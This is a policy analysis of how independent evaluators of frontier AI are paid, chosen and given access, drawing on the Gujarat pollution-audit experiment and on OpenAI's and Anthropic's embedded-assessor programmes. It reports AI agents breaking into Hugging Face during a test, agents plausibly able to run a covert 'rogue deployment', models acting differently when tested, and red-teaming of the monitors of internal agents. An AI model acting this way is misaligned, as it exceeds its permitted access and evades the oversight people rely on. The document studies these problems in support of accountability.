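| Government contracts | Vendors that want to sell to government | Whatever the tender specifies | Some developers can afford not to bid |
| Insurance | Companies with frequent, measurable losses | Checks that lower their premiums | Little reward for preventing rare disasters |
| Legal duties | Every company that the law clearly covers | The least that the regulator will accept | Weak enforcement and moving deadlines |
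| Voluntary commitments | Companies that are willing to let assessors in | Anything from a public relations exercise to a very deep audit | Unwilling companies stay out |

For everyday compliance, officials should probably start with procurement, because a department can write a requirement into its next tender without waiting for a new law. They can later use what they learn from those contracts to write a legal duty that also covers companies that don't sell to government.

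Frontier developers need a legal duty sooner, since neither tenders nor insurers give all of them enough reason to buy a deep assessment. It is hard to decide how much the law should specify. New York prescribed exact calculations, which firms could automate while ignoring everything else. Illinois refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which allows better methods but also lets an auditor sign off after reading a few documents. A law could instead list the questions that every audit must answer, such as whether a determined user can get past the safeguards, and require the auditor to explain how it tested each one. A regulator would still have to read the reports and reject the weak ones.

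## Paying evaluators without making them dependent on the companies they assess

The Illinois law requires frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, but the developers choose and pay that auditor. Most audit markets work this way, and economists and regulators call it the auditee-pays model. It gives auditors a reason to please the companies they assess, which can make the results too favourable even if nobody lies.

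### How honest assessors produce biased results

Suppose the hiring tool's true ratio is 0.7 and its vendor needs a report that shows at least 0.8. An honest auditor who tests 1,000 applications from each group has about a 4% chance of measuring 0.8 or more by luck. If the vendor hires five honest auditors and each uses a fresh sample, the chance that at least one gets such a result rises to about 20%. The vendor can then publish that report and keep the others secret. Five audits cost £100,000, which may be worth paying to win a large customer.

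Evaluators also differ in judgement. In the biological weapons example, one might spend three days trying to get past the model's safeguards and another three weeks, and both might sincerely believe they had done enough. The developer will be tempted to rehire the one who found less. After a few years, the more lenient evaluator has more staff, more money and a longer track record.

Fear of losing a client is much greater in frontier work because there are so few clients. A firm that audits 25 hiring tools a year loses 4% of its revenue if one vendor leaves, while a frontier evaluator with three developers as clients loses a third if one leaves.

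An evaluator that loses a developer's business also loses access to that developer's models. As Brundage and colleagues explain, developers take part voluntarily and negotiate each contract separately, so an evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Refusing fees doesn't solve this. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that took no payment for its best-known inquiry into a developer, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reported.

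Developers can also influence what an evaluator examines and publishes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Companies have good reasons to ask for this, since some details would help attackers or competitors, but readers can't tell whether information was withheld for those reasons or because it was embarrassing.

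Policymakers often cite credit ratings as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio. Some evidence suggests that money affected the ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. Bond sellers paid one agency and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the seller-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

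### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on fixing the problem. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to get an annual environmental audit. The factories hired and paid private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported the results to the state regulator.

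The rules already included several safeguards. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Yet factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

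The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the factory.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
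- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also arranged surprise re-checks at a sample of those factories to compare the auditors' reports under both systems.

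| | Factory chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the figure in the re-checks was 59%. Many auditors had apparently made up readings that were low enough to show compliance but not so low that they would look suspicious.

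The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the factories where they had the new terms, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from selecting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, as the figures for airborne particles show.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those in the comparison group. Most of the fall came from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The average effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduced the effect to 0.11 standard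 deviations.

The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, about one factory in ten had its electricity or water cut off as a punishment. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had ignored them.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. There are also good reasons to combine the changes. If factories could choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. Without re-checks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring pollution, auditors would still skimp on the measurements.

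### Which parts could work for AI

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because pollution is easy to measure again. Two engineers can sample the same pipe ten days apart and compare both results with the same legal limit. An audit of a hiring tool is fairly similar, because a second auditor can run the same version of the tool on the same applications and should get the same ratio.

A frontier risk assessment has no such number. In the biological weapons example, a second team would recruit different participants and might find better ways to question the model. If it found more danger, the first team might have been careless, or just less lucky or less inventive. The model might also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that Apollo Research (2026) lists in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*.

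There would also be too few assessments to judge an evaluator's accuracy. If 1,000 companies had their hiring tools audited each year, re-checking 20% of the audits would give 200 comparisons, but re-checking 20% of the dozen audits in Illinois would give only two or three, probably of different auditors' work.

| Part of the Gujarat system | Hiring tools | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Practical if many auditors offer a similar service | Only among the few evaluators with the right specialism |
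| Fixed fee | A regulator can estimate the cost of a standard test | Costs vary with the model and with what the evaluator finds |
| Surprise re-checks | A second auditor can repeat the whole test | A second evaluator can repeat parts of the work |
| Bonus for accuracy | Possible once there are enough re-checks | Usually no agreed true answer to reward |

For frontier models, officials could have a second evaluator rerun automated tests on a saved copy of the model or grade the same answers again. They could also plant a problem, as in a theoretical proposal that Duflo and colleagues mention, where the person who pays an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A public laboratory could train a hidden dangerous behaviour into a test model and see which of several evaluators find it. This would test their skill, but not whether they would report bad news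 about a company they depend on.

Assignment and fixed fees are the easiest parts to copy because they don't require a second measurement. But the experiment provides no evidence that they would work without re-checks. A frontier evaluator with a guaranteed fee and no risk of a re-check could do a few days of testing and keep the rest of the money.

### Who could pay instead

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the assessed company. Insurers could pay, or business customers in high-stakes sectors could. A regulator could run a fund, an industry body could collect a levy, or governments could combine these methods. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention because an insurer, for example, wants an accurate estimate of the risk. But they find little evidence on how well any of these models works, so they recommend more research rather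 than choosing one.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside the company to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. Anthropic said it would fund this work itself because it was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources" (CNBC, 2026). Siegel-Singh also wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators.

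A voluntary pool solves only part of the problem. If four developers each contribute £5 million a year and one threatens to leave after a harsh report, the fund could lose a quarter of its income, so its managers may prefer gentler evaluators. A compulsory levy avoids this because developers have to pay even if their reports are harsh. If the dozen developers covered by the Illinois law had a combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.05% would raise $50 million a year. That would cover 12 thorough audits at the $3 million each assumed earlier, with $14 million left for re-checks. But lenient evaluators would still get more work if developers could choose who assessed them.

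METR relies on donations and refuses fees. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked two METR employees and a contractor to investigate, and METR took no payment for the work.

The inquiry still depended on OpenAI in other ways. The investigators spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. OpenAI paid for the AI credits the inquiry used, and the inquiry's AI usage cost $400,000, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). An evaluator who relies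 on a developer's credits may have to stop if the developer won't provide more.

| Source of money | Who supports or uses it | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The assessed company | Anthropic, for its current work with Accenture | On the company for both fees and access |
| A pooled fund or levy | Anthropic in the long term; Siegel-Singh | On whoever runs the fund, and on companies that can stop paying |
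| The state | Anthropic in the long term, as an alternative to a pool | On the government |
| Donations, with no fees | METR | On donors for money and on companies for access |

Officials who want independent evaluators have to decide not only who pays but also who chooses the evaluator, who guarantees access and who controls publication. A grant to METR, for example, would not entitle it to see more of a developer's documents.

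### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Apollo Research argued that such access was necessary because tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator also needs to know how a company monitors the models its own staff use.

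In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the attack. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious about speaking to outside evaluators.

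On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control.
- METR will carry out an assessment that is narrower than the one it had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, can see only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved.
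- Goodfire, which develops tools for looking inside AI models, will use them to monitor training runs and investigate unwanted behaviour.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the clearest. OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code, data and training results, and let it query unfinished models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit what evidence Apollo includes.

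Critics said this was far less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Korbak called the original promise an "awkward overpromise". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor.

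OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work for frontier models, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme didn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems fair. Apollo will see much more than an outsider who tests a finished model, but an employee doesn't normally need the company's approval for each colleague they talk to.

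Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. This right may prove useful because, if Apollo asks for 40 interviews and gets 10, it should be able to tell readers. Disclosure is still Apollo's choice, but officials who fund evaluators could require them to publish a list of refused requests and the developer's reason for each.

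### The evaluators' letter and California's recommendations

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators called for common standards in an open letter in September. They want frontier developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff.

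OpenAI's programme meets the request for several groups but not the one for equal access. OpenAI can also redact confidential information, which limits the evaluators' editorial control. Some people who signed the letter work as evaluators and would benefit from more access, but equal access would help outsiders too. When two groups that saw the same evidence disagree, readers can compare their reasoning without wondering whether the disagreement comes from differences in access.

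On 18 November, two days after OpenAI's announcement, California's governor released recommendations from a panel of four experts. The panel wants the state to set safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to Random Length News. CalMatters reported several proposals that would affect the independence of evaluators:

- The state would license independent verification organizations and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. The law signed in September created only a voluntary designation.
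- The state would consider having officials assign evaluators to AI companies.
- Whistleblower protections would also cover contractors and former employees.
- A surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service meant to widen access to AI.

Having the state assign evaluators to developers would copy the first part of the Gujarat system. A developer that can't choose its evaluator can't reward a lenient one with more work, even if it still pays for the evaluation. But the panel suggested only that the state consider assignment. Officials would also need to set fees and arrange re-checks to get closer to the system that worked in Gujarat.

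The surcharge is a weaker idea because it would widen the price gap between basic and thorough audits. At 10%, for example, a developer would pay $50,000 on a basic audit costing $500,000 and $300,000 on a thorough one costing $3 million. A levy on revenue could raise the same amount without discouraging thorough audits. The surcharge also wouldn't make evaluators more independent, since it would pay for computing and leave their fees unchanged.

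None of these recommendations is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous systems. He supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign, but it is unclear whether he supports having the state assign evaluators.

### Dependence on the government of the day

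Public money removes the evaluator's financial dependence on the developer but makes the evaluator dependent on the government. A minister who has just announced a large investment by an AI company may not want a report that its latest model is dangerous, while one who wants stricter laws may prefer an alarming report. Governments also buy AI from these companies, so an unfavorable report can embarrass the department that chose the product.

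The UK's Cabinet Office has taken over both public-sector AI adoption and AISI, so its ministers could end up promoting a model that their own institute considers dangerous.

The Gujarat experiment provides little evidence about this problem because the researchers raised the money for the central pool and assigned the auditors themselves. A state government that ran the same system for ten years might cut the fees, or officials might send friendly auditors to factories with political connections. Before the experiment, the regulator barely looked at the audits it received because it considered them unreliable.

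Governments are still likely to be better funders of frontier risk assessment than developers are. A developer nearly always benefits from a favourable report on its model, while a government has mixed interests and may take the blame if it ignores a serious danger. Voters can also remove a government, though they can only judge how it treats evaluators if they know about it.

Officials can reduce the remaining risk when they write the contract. Suppose an evaluator receives £4 million a year from a grant that the government renews annually. A minister who dislikes a report can let the grant expire. Under a five-year contract with a £4 million cancellation payment, the minister would have to make a visible decision to cancel, and the payment would give the evaluator a year to find other funding. The contract should also let the evaluator publish its conclusions without a minister's approval,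 with a separate security review for details that could help an attacker.

If the government also assigns evaluators to developers, it should publish a list of qualified organisations and draw from it by lottery. An official who can choose the evaluator for each model can pick one likely to give the result the official wants, just as a developer can.

Most of this would be excessive for everyday compliance. Companies can keep paying their auditors if a regulator repeats a random sample of audits and publishes any differences in the results. At £20,000 per audit, repeating 200 a year would cost £4 million.

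## Whether a compliance market grows into frontier capacity

Everyday compliance has far more potential customers than frontier risk assessment. Many companies use hiring tools, chatbots or credit-scoring software, while the Illinois law on frontier AI probably covers about a dozen developers. If firms that grow by serving ordinary companies also learned to assess frontier models, a government could pay to develop one market and get both services.

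DSIT makes roughly this bet in its roadmap, where it writes that its innovation fund will help create an assurance market "equipped to deal with the risks posed by advancing AI capabilities". But the government has said that the fund would focus on the eight sectors of its industrial strategy, and DSIT planned to explore using it for pilots with the UK's AI Adoption Hubs. A pilot with a bank or a car factory would serve those aims well, but it would help with catastrophic risks only if the resulting skills, tools or money carried over to frontier work.

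### The case for growth

Frontier evaluation could draw some of its staff from the UK's AI assurance workforce, which DSIT estimates at 12,572 people. DSIT's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that existing training in cyber security, data science, internal audit and software engineering may teach some of the skills that AI auditors need. Somebody who has spent five years testing banks' chatbots knows how to plan a test, notice a misleading score and report bad results to a client. If one in 100 of these people moved into frontier work, that would be about 125 people, more than twice the full-time staff of METR, which CNBC puts at fewer than 50.

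A large market could also pay for expensive teams. DSIT forecasts £18.8 billion in value added in 2035. If frontier work made up 1% of that, it would be worth £188 million a year.

Ordinary customers can also make an evaluator more independent. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Suppose a firm earns £30 million from everyday work and £3 million from one frontier developer. If the developer leaves after a harsh report, the firm loses 9% of its revenue, whereas a specialist with three such clients would lose a third.

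Compliance firms also have experience assessing organisations, which frontier specialists have neglected. Auditors who certify AI management systems already do this kind of work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer as a whole, including its information security, its governance and how it makes safety decisions. When they reviewed current practice in December 2025, they found that most assessments focused on the models, with comparatively little attention to the organisation.

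Brundage and colleagues recommend consortia and subcontracting where one organisation lacks the necessary expertise. A large certifier could hold the contract, check the developer's records and write the report, while biologists and model testers from smaller organisations did the specialist work.

In 2021 the UK government used cyber security as its model for AI assurance, and the model is encouraging. Many security firms sell both routine compliance checks and penetration tests, in which specialists attack a client's systems with its permission. The routine work gives a firm steady income and clients to whom it can offer the harder service.

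### The case against

The comparison with cyber security also shows where the argument is weakest. Ordinary businesses buy penetration tests because hackers attack them, but very few have a reason to pay for a test of whether a chatbot could help somebody make a biological weapon.

A firm mostly develops the services its customers pay for. Suppose an assurance firm earns £10 million a year from checking hiring tools and chatbots, of which £1 million is profit. A frontier team of six biologists and model testers would cost £1.5 million a year, and the firm can find one developer willing to pay £500,000. The team would lose £1 million a year, the firm's entire profit. A firm ten times larger could afford the loss but would have no better reason to accept it, unless it expected more frontier customers later. Everyday customers can even lead a firm to offer less, as with Eticas's cut-down audit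 for New York employers.

Frontier work also requires hazardous knowledge and deep access, and a bigger market doesn't automatically provide either. A university can run an open course on measuring bias, but it can't safely publish one on the hardest steps in making a pathogen. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators could use only the public interface, and adding 50 assurance firms wouldn't change that unless developers granted deeper access or legislators required it.

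Liability could keep assessors away from the most dangerous systems. In the earlier example, a frontier model still had a 4 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster after an outside assessment. Suppose the assessor would get the blame in a quarter of those cases and would go bankrupt. It then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin on each job. If it makes a profit of £100,000 per job, the decision depends on its size:

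| | Small specialist | Large professional services firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the firm | £5 million | £10 billion |
| Expected loss per job | £500 | £1 million |
| Profit per job | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Worth taking the job? | Yes | No |

Liability therefore deters the large firms that the case for growth depends on. They can cap their liability to the client in the contract, but the cap doesn't bind members of the public who suffer harm, because they haven't signed it. Large auditors have reason to fear for their survival, since the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after failing as Enron's auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose "targeted safe harbors", which would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, without creating a gap in liability. This would make the work more attractive to large firms, but legislators would have to write the protection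 carefully so that it doesn't also cover superficial audits.

Even if a compliance market does build frontier capacity, it may do so too late. DSIT's roadmap gives a market forecast for 2035, but it also describes AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks as increasingly likely "in the near future". Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a certifier needs five years to build a frontier team, its methods may be five years out of date by the time it finishes.

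### Seven things a frontier evaluator needs

Compliance work builds some of the abilities that frontier evaluators need, and the arguments on both sides depend on which ones.

| Component | Does compliance work build it? | What frontier work adds |
|---|---|---|
| Audit procedure | Yes | Judgement where no pass mark exists |
| Quality management | Yes | Little |
| Test software | Partly | Searching for rare failures and testing long, complex tasks |
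| Threat expertise | In cyber security, but hardly in biology | People who know how an attack or a loss of control could happen |
| Drawing out a model's full ability | Hardly | Weeks of skilled effort to get the best performance out of a model |
| Secure handling | Partly | Protection against very capable attackers |
| Access agreements | Partly | Rights to see unreleased models, staff and internal records |

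**Procedure and quality management** transfer well from compliance work to frontier audits. Brundage and colleagues want a frontier audit to follow a standard process, leave a record that others can trace, and give the company a chance to correct factual errors. A certifier that audits against ISO/IEC 42001 already works this way. An evaluator that started as a small research group may have to learn how.

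**Test software** transfers less well because everyday tests usually measure how often a system gets things right. A shop's chatbot that answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly may be good enough. But if a frontier model's safeguards also stop 99% of attempts to get around them, and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Evaluators of frontier models therefore need tools that search for rare failures. Gray Swan, an AI security company, sells a program that automatically attacks AI systems before their release, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*. Ordinary companies also buy such tools because attackers target their chatbots too, so spillover is fairly plausible here.

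Commercial demand for **threat expertise** differs by type of risk. Security firms already understand how hackers work, and ordinary companies pay them for that knowledge. Almost no ordinary companies pay for expertise in biological weapons. Demand for expertise in loss of control is somewhere in between. A bank that uses AI agents wants to know whether they will exceed their permissions, but it probably won't pay for research into whether a model could hide its intentions from its own developer.

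**Elicitation**, or drawing out a model's full ability, is rarely part of compliance work. Few ordinary customers would pay an evaluator to spend three weeks finding out how dangerous their product can be made. A hiring tool gives the same ranking however skilled the auditor is, but a language model may fail a task because the tester worded the question badly, gave it no software tools or stopped too soon. An inexperienced evaluator may then wrongly report that the model can't do the task.

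Larger firms could help the specialists with **secure handling** of sensitive information. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A frontier evaluator may hold a list of working methods for defeating a model's safeguards, which criminals or a foreign intelligence service would want. Large security firms have more experience protecting such secrets than a non-profit with 50 employees.

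**Access agreements** draw on the confidentiality contracts that every auditor uses, but frontier agreements raise unusual problems. For example, Mowshowitz quotes a rule from Apollo's agreement with OpenAI that lets Apollo publish what employees say in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. A compliance lawyer could draft that clause, but the evaluator needs enough bargaining power to get the developer to accept it.

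An evaluator that lacks two of these seven abilities can lose much of the value of the other five. If its staff don't know which laboratory steps are difficult, a well-run audit with excellent records can still miss the danger and give false reassurance. Compliance firms mainly offer the abilities that make good tests credible and repeatable, while threat expertise and elicitation largely determine whether the tests are good.

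### BSI's new schemes and the work of frontier evaluators

BSI is a useful test of the case for growth because it is an established certifier that is expanding in AI. On 14 October 2026, it announced three schemes to add to its existing management system certification. The table compares them with the work of three frontier evaluators.

| Assessor | Main question | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
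| BSI: biometric AI | Is the system ready for the EU AI Act? | Technical documents, quality management and, where relevant, the model and its data |
| BSI: language model applications | Does the finished product work as intended? | The product's answers |
| BSI: product risk management | Does the company identify and control the product's risks? | How the company manages those risks |
| METR | Could a developer lose control of its AI agents? | Unreleased models, monitoring systems and the developer's risk reports |
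| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developer? | Unfinished models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour |
| Transluce | What do OpenAI's own alignment tests miss? | The tests that OpenAI runs on models late in training |

BSI's test of language model applications comes closest to frontier work. Biometric Update reports that it can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic language. BSI's testers will learn to build sets of questions and grade large numbers of answers, which frontier evaluators also have to do. But BSI tests the finished product with the customer's data and protections in place, while testing whether a model can help with biological weapons also requires running it with its protections off.

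BSI bases the risk management assessment on the AI framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. The assessment can cover a single model, so in principle a frontier developer could buy it. The developer would get a technical report, a certificate and the right to use BSI's Mark of Trust. BSI could provide all three without finding out for itself whether the model was dangerous.

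These schemes still support part of the case for growth. BSI has moved from certifying how companies manage AI to testing what AI products do, and its managing director for AI, Omkar Joshi, says it wants to help customers assure AI "end-to-end". Competitors such as SGS and TÜV Rheinland also offer technical tests. But their ordinary customers have more basic needs than frontier testing. In BSI's research, only a quarter of business leaders had a formal AI governance programme, and 28% knew what data their AI models used.

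The frontier evaluators ask much more speculative questions. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

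METR's other work is closer to penetration testing. In March 2026, it reported that an employee had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. A good security firm could probably learn to do this.

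Apollo's project at OpenAI would be harder to copy. Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. It plans to publish two reports. No standard specifies how much evidence is enough for any of these claims, so Apollo's researchers will have to develop the method while they use it.

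### Who pays for the growth of frontier evaluators

METR's money comes almost entirely from people and institutions worried about advanced AI. In 2024, it received $13.6 million in contributions, earned nothing from selling services, and spent $8.2 million, according to its tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a collaborative philanthropic initiative, arranged about $17 million for METR's work, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

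METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, more than five times its contributions for 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay out commitments over several years. If they spread the $71 million over three years, for example, METR would receive about $24 million a year, less than twice the 2024 figure.

METR also receives government money, listing AISI among its funders and earning a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses fees from AI companies but accepts large amounts of free model use from them. None of its listed funding comes from selling routine compliance checks.

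Vals AI instead builds tests of how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. Companies use the results to choose models and check their own products. In August 2026, it raised $40 million from investors at a $400 million valuation, its chief executive announced in *Series A* (Krishnan 2026). CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year.

On the same day, Vals announced a set of "Frontier Risk Benchmarks". They include a cyber security test that it built with academics and an "RSI Index", presumably for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI. Vals is the closest example of spillover among these organisations, because it has ordinary business customers and has started to make tests of frontier risks. But it mostly measured performance before, and probably few of its customers were paying for legal compliance. A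 benchmark also covers only part of a frontier risk assessment, because it doesn't measure how a company controls access to its models or who can switch off the safeguards.

Accenture is the largest company to enter the field so far. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Spread evenly, that would be $400 million a year between them, about 29 times METR's contributions in 2024. These are expectations rather than published contracts, and "building capacity in this area" could range from hiring biologists to training ordinary consultants.

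Anthropic also makes the case for growth most directly. It says that Accenture's understanding of how businesses use AI informs its approach to safety, and that Accenture will bring this perspective to evaluating Anthropic's models. That understanding could plausibly help with evaluating misuse inside companies or agents that exceed their permissions, but it is much less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

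### Where seven evaluators started

If compliance work regularly produced frontier evaluators, some of the organisations that frontier developers rely on should have started in compliance. The sample below is the five evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI announced for embedded work in autumn 2026, plus two commercial firms that have recently raised money. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four of the five.

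| Organisation | Frontier work in 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Embedded at OpenAI; tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release | Research: part of the Alignment Research Center until 2023 |
| Apollo Research | Embedded at OpenAI | Research on deceptive behaviour in AI |
| Transluce | Embedded at OpenAI | Non-profit AI research |
| Goodfire | Embedded at OpenAI | Research on the inner workings of models |
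| Faculty | Embedded at Anthropic | Applied AI for businesses and governments |
| Gray Swan | Tests the security of frontier models | Security research at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Vals AI | Publishes benchmarks of frontier risks | Benchmarks of professional work |

Five of the seven began in research, including one in security research, and two in commercial AI services. None began in compliance.

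This sample is very small and isn't random. Two developers chose five of the seven organisations, mostly to study whether models behave as intended. Even if the sample were random, finding no former compliance firms in it would be consistent with a true share of up to about a third. The list also has no specialist in biological weapons.

System cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model, could provide a larger sample. RegTech Analyst reports that Gray Swan is named in 11 recent system cards, and Krishnan says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals's results in theirs. This sample would still miss some evaluators, because developers sometimes don't name them, as Brundage and colleagues found.

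Biology is at least a partial exception. Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting firms, has helped Anthropic develop tests of its models' knowledge of virology. But at least some of Deloitte's expertise came from outside its auditing work. In 2024, it bought the business of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.

### Growth from the compliance market or beside it

Accenture followed a similar route when it bought Faculty. Faculty began in 2014, built an early-warning system for the National Health Service during the Covid-19 pandemic and has worked for more than 250 customers, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). It was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic on AI safety when Accenture announced the purchase in January 2026. The case is decent evidence that a company with ordinary customers can learn frontier work and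 that a large firm can then buy that ability.

An acquisition doesn't immediately add evaluators, because the same people change employers. It may lead to more if the new owner pays for extra staff. Of these cases, Accenture's expected $1 billion investment is the best evidence for growth, because most of Accenture's income comes from helping ordinary organisations. But Accenture announced the investment together with a frontier developer that had agreed to pay for the work, so it had a customer before it built the team.

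Accenture's ordinary business also creates a problem, because a consultancy that helps clients install AI may earn money from the same models it evaluates. In that case, having many customers protects its independence much less than one would infer from the earlier 9% figure, since a dispute with the developer could also harm its business with those customers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers had signed an open letter by 18 September saying that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers.

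Some expertise is moving in the opposite direction, from frontier work to everyday services. Gray Swan's founders spent more than a decade studying attacks on AI systems. Their company now sells ordinary businesses protection against them, and the data company Snowflake has built that protection into its own products. Rajiv Dattani, listed as METR's chief operating officer in its 2024 tax filing, had moved by January 2026 to the AI Underwriting Company, where he works on insurance and standards for AI. These cases suggest that money for frontier research can also improve everyday assurance, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

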